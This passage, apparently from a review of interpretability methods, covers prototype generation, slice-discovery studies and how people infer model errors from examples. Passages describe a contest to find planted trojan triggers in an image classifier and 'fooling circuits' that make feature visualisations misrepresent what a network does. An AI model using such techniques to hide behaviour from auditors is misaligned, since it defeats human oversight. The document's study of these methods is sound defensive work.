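Tagade and Rumbelow give no margins of error for the accuracies, but we can estimate them. For two groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ pictures with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

With 50 pictures in each group, the 12.5-point difference in accuracy between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people has a standard error of 9.4 points. The 95% interval runs from about −6 to +31 points, so the network may be far less accurate on darker-skinned people, equally accurate, or slightly more accurate. If the true accuracies were equal, a gap of at least 12.5 points in the predicted direction would occur about 9% of the time. A study would need about 220 pictures per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

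The reported accuracy of 72.5% also doesn't fit the stated group size of 50, since 36 correct answers would give 72% and 37 would give 74%. Groups of 40 would fit both reported accuracies (29 and 24 correct). Perhaps some pictures were unusable. With groups of 40, the interval would be slightly wider, from −8 to +33 points.

The paper doesn't give the number of mortarboard pictures in each group, so it's unclear whether chance could explain the 21.8-point difference. If each group had 50 pictures, the interval would be about +7 to +36 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. But neither accuracy is possible with exactly 50 pictures. The smallest group that could give 92.3% has 13 pictures, and the smallest that could give 70.5% has 44. With those sizes, a gap this large in the predicted direction would occur about 10% of the time by an exact test if faces made no difference.

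The gown probabilities are somewhat better evidence. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much it can vary around a given average. If both groups had 50 pictures, the rise from 0.05 to 0.25 would be at least 2.9 standard errors, however the individual values were spread. The extra errors also seem to involve the predicted class. In pictures without faces, "academic gown" received about 22% of the probability that didn't go to "mortarboard", compared with 76% in pictures with faces.

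### What else could explain the mortarboard result?

Pictures of mortarboards with and without faces probably differ in other ways too. A cap photographed alone is likely to fill more of the picture, and a cap on someone's head usually comes with hair, shoulders and a collar. Any of these differences could make the network favour "academic gown". Covering only the face in each photograph would show how much the face matters. The previous section described a similar test, in which researchers recoloured the leaves of maples and oaks.

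It is also unclear how much the prototypes helped. Graduates usually wear gowns and mortarboards together, so someone who knew only the two class names might have guessed that the network confuses them, and that a person in the picture makes this worse. A fair test would compare predictions made from prototypes with predictions made from the class names alone.

One pair of classes is too few to estimate how often such predictions succeed. Tagade and Rumbelow don't say how they chose the pair or whether they tried others. If someone examines many pairs and reports only the most striking one, a successful prediction for that pair is weak evidence about the other pairs.

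Even so, Leap Labs, the company where both researchers worked, built the idea into its software. The software generates prototypes and lists other classes that share features with each one, an overlap called "entanglement". Its documentation describes entanglement, especially if unexpected, as a very good indicator of likely misclassifications, but gives no figures to support this. It also notes that some entanglement is normal, for example between cats and dogs, because both have fur.

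### Finding faults that someone planted

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that tested generated images on errors whose cause the organisers knew. They had trained a network to contain *trojans*, faults in which a particular trigger makes the network give a particular wrong answer. For example, a spoon in a picture could make the network label the picture "lawn mower". Entrants knew the wrong answers for four secret trojans and had to find the triggers.

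Tagade and Rumbelow entered with a modified version of Prototype Generation and identified three of the four.

| Trigger | Wrong answer | How often the trigger worked | Their guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | Spoon |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | Carrot |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | Chair |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | Christmas tree |

The three correct guesses are unlikely to have been luck, since the triggers could have been almost any object, and nobody would expect a carrot to make a network output "drum". In this respect the competition was a better test than the gown and mortarboard, where someone could guess the confusion from the class names alone. However, the entrants knew that each of these classes had a hidden trigger, whereas someone inspecting an ordinary network doesn't know which classes have unusual errors, or whether any do.

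The one trigger they missed was the one that worked most often. With only four cases, this could easily be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the most common errors are the easiest to see in a prototype.

In the competition report, Tagade and Rumbelow explain that maximising the logit, as they had done for the gown and the mortarboard, tended to hide subtle features such as triggers behind the stronger natural features of a class. An image of a lawn mower is the most obvious way to raise the "lawn mower" logit, and a trigger such as a spoon may add little to it. The original method could therefore miss an unusual cause of errors even when the network responds to it. They replaced the logit with an objective based on cosine similarity, and generated several prototypes per class while rewarding differences between them, but natural features still often dominated.

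Two other entries found all four triggers. One of them, by Nicolson, generated no images. It tested how sensitive the network was to a long list of words and compared the results with those of an ordinary ImageNet network. This made the trojans stand out, because natural features of a class affect both networks. A viewer who has only one network's prototypes can't make that comparison.

### The objection that generated images are unreliable

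Before Prototype Generation appeared, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) argued in *Don't trust your eyes* that nobody should rely on *feature visualisation*, the general practice of generating an image that strongly activates some part of a network. They supported this with an engineered example, a measurement and a mathematical proof.

The example is a *fooling circuit*. Suppose one unit of a network responds to feathers and another to donuts. Geirhos and colleagues add a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from generated images with 99.5% accuracy. The circuit passes on the feather unit's activation for photographs and the donut unit's for generated images. Someone who generates an image to activate this circuit therefore gets a donut, although the circuit responds to feathers in photographs.

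They installed such circuits throughout the final layer of InceptionV1, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could shuffle the generated images between classes or replace them with the Mona Lisa. With a second technique, which needs no classifier, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same image without changing the network's accuracy.

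This is a serious problem for an auditor inspecting a network that someone else trained, since a company could hide a bias in the same way. It matters less to people who trained the network themselves. Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that their method doesn't address fooling circuits. Comparing the activations with those for real photographs of the class might expose a crude swap, such as a donut for a feather, but probably not a small change to the face above a gown.

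Geirhos and colleagues then tested an unmanipulated network, InceptionV1. In the first two thirds of its layers, activations for generated images of a class differed from activations for photographs of that class about as much as activations for photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Prototype Generation was designed to overcome this problem, and its higher scores are a reasonable answer to it. But Geirhos and colleagues describe their check as necessary and not sufficient, so a method that passes it may still mislead.

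### What the impossibility result proves

Feature visualisation searches for the input that maximises a function $f$, such as a logit. In their proof, Geirhos and colleagues generously assume that the viewer knows exactly which inputs maximise and minimise $f$, and the value of $f$ at each. They then ask how well the viewer can predict $f(x)$ for a new input $x$.

A viewer who always guesses the midpoint between the maximum and minimum is never wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no other way of using the images can guarantee a smaller error. For every function, there is another with the same maximum and minimum at the same inputs on which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range. This holds for neural networks, even those trained to fit a dataset.

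For example, the functions $x^{10}$ and $x^{1/10}$ both rise from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, but at $x = 0.5$ the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.93. Someone who knows only the two endpoints can't even tell whether the value in the middle is nearer to the maximum or the minimum. Geirhos and colleagues prove that this weaker kind of prediction also can't be guaranteed for neural networks. The guarantees exist only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input.

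The gown prototype is an image with a very high gown logit, but according to the theorem, this does not determine the logits of ordinary gown photographs. The lighter-skinned face in the prototype makes it plausible that such faces also raise the gown logit in photographs, but a network in which they do not could still produce the same prototype.

Tagade and Rumbelow reply that the same is true of any evaluation, since two networks can give identical answers on a test set and still differ on some future input. They therefore recommend prototypes as a complement to test sets and don't claim that prototypes give formal guarantees.

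This reply is partly right, because the theorem describes the worst case and trained networks may be much more regular than the functions that the proof constructs. But a random test set without errors puts an upper limit on the error rate, as in the rule of three, however the network works. Generated gowns can't provide such a limit, no matter how many there are, because they aren't a sample of the pictures that the network will classify in use.

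Geirhos and colleagues advise using feature visualisation to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it, and looking at real examples as well. The gown and mortarboard study largely followed this advice by using prototypes to form hypotheses and photographs to test them, but it used too few photographs.

### When the eye and the network disagree

A viewer can also see correctly what an image contains but misjudge which part of it matters. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues examined this in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), using ProtoPNet, a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with patches of its training photographs. The network had ten patches for each of 200 species. Unlike the generated images of whole classes above, these patches are real examples of parts, such as a beak or a foot.

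To find out what a patch meant to the network, they changed the colour hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of a bird picture and measured how far its similarity to the patch fell:

$$\text{importance} = g - \hat g$$

Here $g$ is the similarity score for the original picture and $\hat g$ the score for the altered one. They adjusted the five changes so that each had the same average effect on the network's internal representation. Otherwise a characteristic might have seemed important only because they had altered it more.

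One patch showed webbed feet, but the most similar test pictures from other species showed birds with red feet, where a viewer might expect other web-footed birds. The scores indicated that hue mattered much more than shape. Another patch seemed to represent a red eye but matched birds with dark and light stripes around a black eye. A third, from the spotted catbird, was green, but the network matched it to a patch of a different colour because both had a dotted texture.

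Patches that look alike can also differ in what they represent. Several patches of white pelicans looked very similar, but one responded mainly to shape and contrast, two to hue and another to texture. However, in most of the 93 pairs of patches that were very close in the network's embedding, both patches depended on similar characteristics.

Nauta and colleagues assumed how people would interpret the patches without asking them, so their examples can't show how often people misinterpret patches. They do show that a patch can be interpreted in several ways and that the obvious interpretation can be wrong. The generated gown is ambiguous in the same way. Its light-skinned face might raise the gown logit because of the skin colour, because it is a bright oval above dark cloth, or simply because it is a face. Changing only the colour of the face in the prototype and measuring the logit again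 would help to separate these explanations.

In a more extreme case, a prototype that clearly shows one class can count towards another. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu, 2025) describes a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from all other digits. The network stores four prototypes as vectors, and a decoder turns each into an image. The final layer calculates the distance from an input to every prototype and multiplies these distances by learned weights.

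One of the four prototypes was an unmistakable image of a 0, but when the researchers converted the weights into votes, 66% of its vote went to "other digits". The network still correctly labelled the twelve test images closest to it, all of which were zeros. Its answer depends on the distances to all four prototypes, so the other three can outweigh a vote in the wrong direction. Neither the image nor the network's overall test accuracy of 99.83% would have revealed that this prototype's vote was wrong.

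This exact reversal shouldn't occur with Prototype Generation, which creates each image by raising the logit of its own class. Another result from the same study is more relevant to generated images in general. In a network for all ten digits, García-Cuesta and colleagues replaced the learned prototypes with fixed random vectors and trained the rest of the network. Accuracy was about the same, and the decoder still produced sharp images of digits. A clear, realistic image can therefore come mostly from the component that generates it. Both experiments used small images of handwritten digits, so they show that such mismatches are possible, but not how common they are in photographs.

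### Newer ways to generate prototypes

Recent methods mainly make the images easier to recognise. Instead of maximising a logit, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a generated image until the activations in each channel of the network have a similar distribution to those produced by real photographs of the class. This discourages the repeated eyes or petals that often fill images made by maximising a logit, since few real photographs activate a channel in so many places at once.

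A ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended class, compared with 29% for MACO, a leading earlier method. A separate model, CLIP, recognised 67% of VITAL's images and 69% of real photographs. Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to rate or describe the images, and VITAL did best in this study too.

None of these measurements tests whether the images help anyone predict errors. More realistic images may even make people more likely to overestimate how much the network relies on a feature. Because VITAL copies the activations caused by real photographs, its image of a class can include whatever those photographs have in common, even if the network barely uses it. Görgün and colleagues try to avoid this problem for individual neurons by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the neuron. Otherwise, if most bird photographs contain grass, the image for a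 beak neuron might show grass as well. VITAL also needs photographs of each class, although one of the main reasons for generating prototypes was to avoid depending on data.

In one example, they do come close to predicting an error. They found that the channels most relevant to "pineapple" seemed to respond to groups of fruit, which are common in the training pictures, and interpreted this as a sign of overfitting. If they are right, the network should do worse on a pineapple by itself, or label some bowls of other fruit as pineapples. Testing it on a few hundred photographs could settle whether it does either.

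Image generators such as diffusion models, which *DEXTER* (2025) uses to explain vision models, can also produce realistic pictures. But as with ProDG, some features of a picture may come from the generator rather than the classifier. If a generator tends to draw graduates with light skin, a light-skinned face above a gown is weaker evidence about the classifier.

Methods that work on one network may also fail on another. *SpiderNets* (2025) generated images for networks that predict how much fear a picture causes. Settings that gave usable images on a ResNet gave iridescent patterns on the newer ConvNeXtV2, and people could hardly interpret them. The paper displayed the nine images with the highest activation out of 500 per network. That is a sensible way to choose illustrations, but viewers see only the most extreme results.

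Work on other kinds of network suggests that what activates a feature most strongly may be a poor guide to its usual role. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) generates images for features inside a diffusion model, which produces a picture over many time-steps. For one feature, the image that activated it most strongly came from a time-step at which the feature was less often active.

Automating the second half of the gown study is a more promising way to predict errors. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an AI agent writes several hypotheses about a classifier's biases, such as a dependence on the setting, the lighting or a person's age. It then tests them by comparing the classifier's confidence scores on different images, and revises them based on the results. The agent can test many more ideas than a person with two prototypes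 and a web search. An agent that tests a hundred ideas will find some differences by chance, so it is more important to confirm the remaining hypotheses on new photographs.

To learn whether prototypes reveal errors, researchers would need to generate them for many randomly chosen pairs of classes and ask people to predict whether the classifier confuses each pair, and in which direction. A second group would make the same predictions from the class names, and a third from a few random photographs. Comparing each group's predictions with the classifier's confusion matrix would show what the prototypes add.

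## Experiments with people: rules inferred from displayed examples

People often make mistakes when they describe where a model fails after looking at its errors. Even when software has grouped the errors for them, only about 60% of their descriptions are correct. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to write *behavioural hypotheses*, each describing a group of inputs, such as pictures of broccoli on pizza, on which the student believed the model did worse than usual. The researchers then tested the hypotheses on more pictures, which earlier studies of such software had seldom done.

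### Domino and PlaneSpot

Johnson and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, to list the objects in everyday photographs from COCO. For each of five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they used only photographs that contained it, so every error meant that the network had missed it.

For each object, the researchers made 12 slices, which are groups of images on which the network often makes mistakes. Two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, produced four slices each, and the other four were random draws from the network's errors, as a baseline. Each participant described 12 of the 60 slices, and each slice was described by three people, which gave 180 hypotheses. For each slice, participants saw 20 images with the network's misses marked in red. They had also seen 40 random photographs of the object, which gave them some idea of what was normal.

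Domino and PlaneSpot both cluster images using their embeddings and information about the network's output, so images tend to be grouped together if they look alike and the network produces similar outputs for them. Domino takes its embeddings from CLIP, which represents pictures and captions in the same space. It returns the clusters where the network's predictions differ most from the true labels. PlaneSpot uses the embeddings of the network under study and ranks clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. A cluster of 50 images with 30 errors scores 18, so it ranks above a cluster of 20 images with 18 errors, which scores 16.2.

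To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by how well they fitted the description. They then went through the top 80 by eye and kept up to 40 that really did fit. The *performance gap* is

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy on the object} - \text{accuracy on the described group}$$

and a hypothesis counted as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. For the accuracy on the object, they used the 100 photographs that CLIP rated most similar to the object's name. CLIP tends to retrieve clear, easy pictures, so comparing its selection with all photographs of the object would have been unfair. The network found the broccoli in 88% of CLIP's selection, for example, but in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs.

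### How many hypotheses were correct?

The researchers left out 44 of the 180 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 matching images for each. Of the remaining 136, 70 were correct (51%). The table also gives results for two other checks. One compares the described group with all photographs of the object. The other makes the same comparison, but searches for images that fit the description better than they fit the object's name alone.

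| Display | Images that fitted the hypothesis, out of 20 | Correct, main check | Correct, compared with all photographs | Correct, other search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All | not reported | 51% | 37% | 68% |

Domino did better than random errors on all three checks. PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors could be due to chance, and so could most of its shortfall against Domino. The order of the three displays is more certain than the percentages, because the overall share of correct hypotheses ranges from 37% to 68% depending on how one looks for matching images.

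Participants found the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors, and more of the images fitted their descriptions. But this didn't make the descriptions more likely to be right. Among the hypotheses based on these slices, the rank correlation between the number of fitting images and correctness was 0.06, or 0.08 using the size of the performance gap instead of correctness. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall. With about 85 hypotheses, the data are compatible with a correlation between roughly −0.15 and 0.3, so a weak relationship is possible but a strong one is very unlikely.

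The three people who saw the same slice often disagreed. All three wrote equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of the slices from the two programs, and they wrote three different ones for 30%. These figures may overstate agreement, because a pair of hypotheses counted as equivalent if either of two annotators judged it so. By that rule, 48 of the 120 pairs were equivalent, but both annotators judged only 26 to be equivalent.

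People can disagree about a slice and both be right, because a network can do badly on several overlapping groups. The instructions also asked for a single concept per slice, even if the slice seemed to contain several. In a pilot study without this rule, people wrote descriptions such as "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". Under the rule, two people who both noticed these two concepts could easily report different ones.

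### Why a coherent slice can mislead

Johnson and colleagues attribute the result to the programs' goal of finding groups with many errors. A program can meet this goal by picking out the errors within a group and leaving out the correct answers, even if the network does no worse on the group as a whole.

Suppose the network misses a quarter of all airplanes and the same share of airplanes at dusk. Because the clustering uses the network's output, it may put the missed airplanes at dusk in one cluster and the detected ones in another. A participant then sees 20 dusk pictures, nearly all misses, and writes that the network fails at dusk. This description fits the images shown, but it is wrong because the network misses airplanes no more often at dusk than overall. The display of robins in snow, in the section on small and selected samples, was misleading in the same way.

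The participants had no way to find this out from the slice. Several asked for more images than the 20 on display, and one wanted to retrieve others from the dataset to test a description. The researchers suggest that software should let people retrieve more images while forming a hypothesis, and that it should look for images that contradict the hypothesis as well as those that resemble the slice.

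### How far the result can be trusted

Counting the 44 excluded hypotheses would put the share correct between 39% of the 180, if all 44 were wrong, and 63%, if all were right. The exclusions also seem uneven. An appendix gives group sizes that add up to 138 rather than 136, but the published percentages fit 18 correct out of 51 for random errors, 20 out of 41 for PlaneSpot and 32 out of 44 for Domino. That would mean nine exclusions for random errors, 19 for PlaneSpot and 16 for Domino. If all the excluded Domino hypotheses were wrong and all the excluded random-error ones were right, Domino's lead over random errors would shrink from 38 points to 8.

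The individual verdicts are also noisy. If the network finds 85% of airplanes but only 75% of those in some group, a check with 15 matching images will measure a gap of more than 20 points about a fifth of the time. The check will also often reject a hypothesis whose true gap is slightly more than 20 points.

Domino may also have had an unfair advantage. It groups images by their CLIP embeddings, and the check used CLIP to search the same collection of photographs. The search may therefore have returned some of the images that Domino had selected because the network missed them, which would make Domino's hypotheses look better than they are.

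Finally, no participants wrote hypotheses without seeing any errors, so we can't tell how much of even the 35% for random errors came from the pictures. A student of machine learning might correctly guess without them that networks miss skis that are small or half hidden. The participants were all students with some training in the field, and they studied one network on everyday photographs. A radiologist looking at slices of X-rays might do better, or might have stronger preconceptions.

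### Learning a rule that really exists

Nobody knows the full list of true rules in an ordinary network. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) avoided this problem by simulating an AI whose errors followed a simple rule. They divided short Wikipedia passages into 11 topics, such as soccer or politics, and the AI answered questions about them. On each topic it was either always right or always wrong.

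Crowd workers could answer a question themselves or leave it to the AI. Before the test, 50 of them worked through nine teaching examples. After answering each one, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, and two contrasting examples, one from inside the region where the lesson applied and one from just outside it. They also saw a list of typical words and then wrote a rule about when to trust the AI.

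Of the 50 workers, 25 drew the right lessons. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, or that concerned the type of question instead of the topic. One such rule was that the AI is good at "people", when the true group was something like musicians. The other 11 wrote irrelevant explanations. In a second group of 50, who learned from examples chosen by another method and didn't see the contrasting pairs, only 14 drew the right lessons. The contrasts probably helped, but the two groups' training also differed in other ways.

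The simulated AI was a very favourable case, because every error followed a rule that a person could state in a few words. Even so, taught workers as a group scored only slightly higher than untaught workers on a 100-point measure of accuracy (58.2 compared with 57.6), although the untaught workers had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Workers with accurate rules scored 62.8, and those with inaccurate rules scored 53.5. That difference may be partly because careful people do better at both tasks.

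### Small samples and varied samples

Psychologists had found much earlier that people trust small samples too much. In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers* (1971), Tversky and Kahneman asked research psychologists to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had given a statistically significant result, and to estimate the probability that a repetition with 10 more people would also be significant. The median estimate was 85%. If the true effect is as large as the first experiment suggested, the correct probability is a little under 50%.

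Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people expect even a small random sample to resemble the population closely. Someone with this expectation who sees five robins on lawns will be too confident that nearly all robins in the collection sit on lawns. Tversky and Kahneman's respondents had statistical training, so the students in the slice experiment may not have been protected by their own training. However, the questions were about statistics, not pictures, so this is indirect evidence about people who look at exemplars.

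People are more sensible about variety. In *Category-Based Induction* (1990), Osherson, Smith and colleagues found that people think a property is more likely to hold for all mammals if hippos and hamsters share it than if hippos and rhinos do. Their model explains this by *coverage*, the average similarity between each member of the category and whichever example is closest to it. For $n$ members $x_i$ and a set $S$ of examples,

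$$\text{coverage}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_{z\in S} s(x_i, z)$$

where $s$ is a measure of similarity. Take the ten robins from the discussion of MMD-critic, eight on lawns and two in snow, with similarities of 0.8 for the same background and 0.1 for different ones. Two lawn robins have a coverage of 0.70, and a lawn robin with a snow robin has 0.84. People should therefore find the mixed pair more convincing. MMD-critic chose the two lawn robins, because it tries to match the proportions in the data. A display can thus be a good summary by a statistical measure and still give a viewer weaker grounds for a general rule.

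But people don't always consider variety. Proffitt, Coley and Medin, in *Expertise and Category-Based Induction* (2000), told tree experts some of the species that each of two diseases infects, then asked which disease was more likely to affect all trees. The experts often ignored how varied the species were and instead reasoned about how a disease might spread. This was reasonable, since they knew things about trees that matter more than overall similarity. An engineer who knows how a network was trained may likewise have good reasons to discount variety.

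People's beliefs about how the examples were chosen also matter. In *The Diversity Effect in Inductive Reasoning Depends on Sampling Assumptions* (2019), Hayes, Navarro and colleagues told some participants that a helpful person had selected the examples, and others that the selection was random. Varied examples were clearly more persuasive than similar ones when participants believed the selection was deliberate, but the difference was smaller when they believed it was random. Most of the change was in how they treated similar examples. If someone deliberately shows you only hippos and rhinos, you may infer that the property is limited to large animals, but you would have no such reason to infer this if the examples were drawn at random.

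This suggests that a viewer who mistakes a selected set of near-identical pictures for a random sample will generalise too far. If so, telling viewers how a program chose its pictures might be an easy way to reduce the error. It would not always be enough, because the slice experiment's instructions explained that the programs look for groups with many errors.

### Do exemplars help people predict a model's answers?

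A person can also use exemplars to predict what the model will do with a particular input, without stating a rule. Three papers have tested this experimentally: *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021), and *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021).

| Experiment | What participants had to say | Baseline | With exemplars |
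|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | The model's answer to a new input | 69.7% | 2.6 points lower |
| Hase and Bansal | The model's answer to an altered input | 63.1% | 9.5 points higher |
| Yang and colleagues | Which of two labels the model gave | 49.8% | 55.0%, with heatmaps as well |
| Kim and colleagues, ProtoPNet | Which of four labels was correct | 25% (chance) | 54.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, ProtoTree | Which of four labels was correct | 25% (chance) | 33.8% |

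Hase and Bansal tested 32 students on two classifiers. One judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the first kind of test, students studied 16 examples with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers to new inputs. They studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the second kind, they saw an input with the classifier's answer and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one.

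The researchers made sure the model was right on half the inputs, so nobody could do well by simply giving the true answer. Their prototype explanation showed the stored training example most similar to the input, and the words or features that made it similar. Because the baseline already included examples, the experiment measures what this explanation added to them, not whether examples help at all.

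The gain of 9.5 points for altered inputs has a 95% interval from about 1 to 18 points. It was the only significant result among ten comparisons, which tested five kinds of explanation on two kinds of test. If no explanation had any effect, there would be a 40% chance of at least one such result, assuming the comparisons were independent. Scores on altered inputs rose by 2.5 to 9.5 points with all five kinds of explanation, so practice may also have contributed. The students' ratings of an explanation didn't predict whether they would answer correctly after seeing it.

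Yang and colleagues used images in their experiment, which makes it more relevant to the classifiers discussed so far. They asked 631 people to predict which of two labels a ResNet-50 had given to a photograph. Some participants saw only the photograph. Others also saw two training images from each class, heatmaps of the pixels that had influenced the network, or both.

People without help mostly assumed that the network would give the same answer as they would. They correctly predicted its label in 85% of cases where it was right and 33% of cases where it was wrong. With examples and heatmaps, the first figure fell to 79% and the second rose to 44%. Their overall score rose because the researchers had chosen twice as many errors as correct answers. If both rates stayed the same on other pictures, the examples and heatmaps would lower the overall score for any network that is right more than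 about 64% of the time, as most useful classifiers are.

The improvement in spotting errors came from the heatmaps. Across all conditions, adding examples made no significant difference, whether the network was right or wrong. Examples chosen to be helpful did better than random ones when the network was right, but not significantly better when it was wrong. This is discouraging because the selection method was given the network's answer and picked examples that pointed towards it. Someone who looks at the prototypes of two classes to find confusions doesn't have that help.

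Participants were also worse at predicting errors on familiar classes, probably because people find it hard to imagine a network confusing two classes that they can easily tell apart.

HIVE tested two networks that decide using prototypes: ProtoPNet, the bird classifier from the previous section, and ProtoTree, which compares a picture with one patch after another in a decision tree. Each experiment had 50 participants, who saw no species names and so had to rely on the matched patches.

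On pictures that the network had classified correctly, participants who saw four possible labels with the patches supporting each picked the correct label more often than chance (see table). In a separate task, participants saw one prediction at a time and said whether they believed it. They accepted 73% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions, but also 54% of its wrong ones. For ProtoTree, the figures were 66% and 63%. Matching patches thus made wrong predictions look convincing and gave people little help in rejecting them.

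The participants' similarity ratings differed from the networks' similarity scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the two was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the correlations were negative, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These results support the earlier finding, from altered pictures of birds, that the obvious interpretation of a patch may not be what the network responds to.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE did not show people the process the network uses. HIVE separated the patches by class, hid the strength of each match, and asked for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, on which people often disagree. The objection is fair if the aim is to judge ProtoPNet as its designers intended. It matters less for people who see exemplars without scores, which is the more common situation.

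### When a language model writes the hypothesis

In several newer tools, a program rather than a person describes the slice. *VISLIX* (2025) generates sentences about what the images in a slice have in common and why the model might fail on them. Users can correct these sentences, or type in their own hypothesis and see how the model performs on the matching images. This is close to the immediate checking that participants in the slice experiment asked for.

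Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, measured how well descriptions of a model's failures identify its known weaknesses. They used questions labelled by topic, including school mathematics problems sorted by skill. A topic counted as a known weakness if the model got at least a third of the questions on it wrong. Four methods then produced descriptions of the model's failures, and a language model, o3-mini, scored how well these matched the known weaknesses, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match).

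The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the wrongly answered questions and ask what they had in common. Across seven sets of errors, its descriptions scored between 2.9 and 4.5. A method that first clusters the questions by their embeddings scored at most 3.1 with the same information. The researchers judged that a description scoring 4 is usually good enough to teach, while one scoring 3 often leaves out something important.

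These scores don't measure how many of the descriptions were correct. For each known weakness, only the best match among a method's descriptions counted, so false hypotheses didn't lower the score. On one set of mathematics questions, all five topics counted as weaknesses, so a method could have got a perfect score by listing the topics without knowing anything about the errors. The simple method scored highest on this set. The slice experiment measured the share of hypotheses that were right, and a good tool needs to do well on both measures.

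Stringham and colleagues also taught descriptions of failures to 20 people, mostly doctoral students and friends from their own circle. The participants first decided whether they would rely on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, for each of 20 questions. They then read descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 improved. There was no untaught group, so some of the gain may come from seeing the questions twice, but most of the subject areas in which participants improved were ones the descriptions mentioned.

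The participants got worse on four subjects. On questions about moral scenarios, their share of correct judgements fell from 64% to 12%. They seem to have applied descriptions to questions the descriptions didn't fit. So a correct rule can still mislead people who can't tell which inputs it covers.

Many developers of slice tools still judge them by coherence. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding slices with high error that are as coherent as possible, so that they are easy to interpret. *CB-SLICE* (2026) ranks slices by how consistent their errors are and how tightly they cluster. Such scores may help people find a description, but a slice of missed airplanes at dusk would score well on both consistency and clustering. In the user study in *HiBug2* (2025), four practitioners compared two tools for coherence, coverage, insight and overall experience.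 Their preferences can't show whether their hypotheses were correct.

Other work addresses this problem. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) repeats the warning that a model often does not underperform on the whole group that a misleading slice suggests. Its tool tries to find *all* the examples that fit a description, so that a person can test a hypothesis instead of only forming one. *GH-ESD* (2025) scores how strongly each case fits a hypothesis, and accepts the hypothesis only if errors become more frequent as the fit gets stronger. The hypothesis about airplanes at dusk would fail this test, because the airplanes that the network detected fit the description just as well as those it missed.

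## Describing a neuron from the examples that activate it most

People and language models also describe parts of a network from small sets of examples, and their descriptions often fit those examples better than they fit other inputs. The part may be a single *neuron*, a unit that computes one number, its *activation*, for each input. Researchers collect the pictures or texts that activate the neuron most strongly and write down what those inputs have in common.

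Describing a neuron from the examples that activate it most is the same inference as generalising about a class from a few pictures of it. A neuron works like a yes/no classifier that outputs "yes" when its activation exceeds a threshold. The examples that activate it most are prototypical members of the "yes" class, and the description should hold for the whole class.

Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 pictures in a collection, 600 of robins and 400 of bramblings, and the robins activate it more strongly. The 20 strongest examples are then all robins, so a viewer will probably describe the neuron as "robins". This description is *too narrow*, because it misses 40% of the pictures that activate the neuron. "Birds" would cover all 1,000, but if the collection holds 5,000 birds, four fifths of them don't activate the neuron, so "birds" is *too broad*. Two standard measures separate these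 faults:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{active inputs that fit the description}}{\text{all inputs that fit the description}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{active inputs that fit the description}}{\text{all active inputs}}$$

If the collection has no other robins, "robins" has a precision of 100% and a recall of 60%. "Birds" has a precision of 20% and a recall of 100%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.75 for "robins" and 0.33 for "birds".

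### From activations to a scored description

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers now describe the *features* of a sparse autoencoder instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a few features on a long list. Like a neuron, each feature is active on some inputs and not on others.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure. They ran language models on 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) of web text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they selected 40 passages of 32 tokens and marked the active tokens. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, used these passages to write a short description of the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025)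 calls this general approach standard for both neurons and features.
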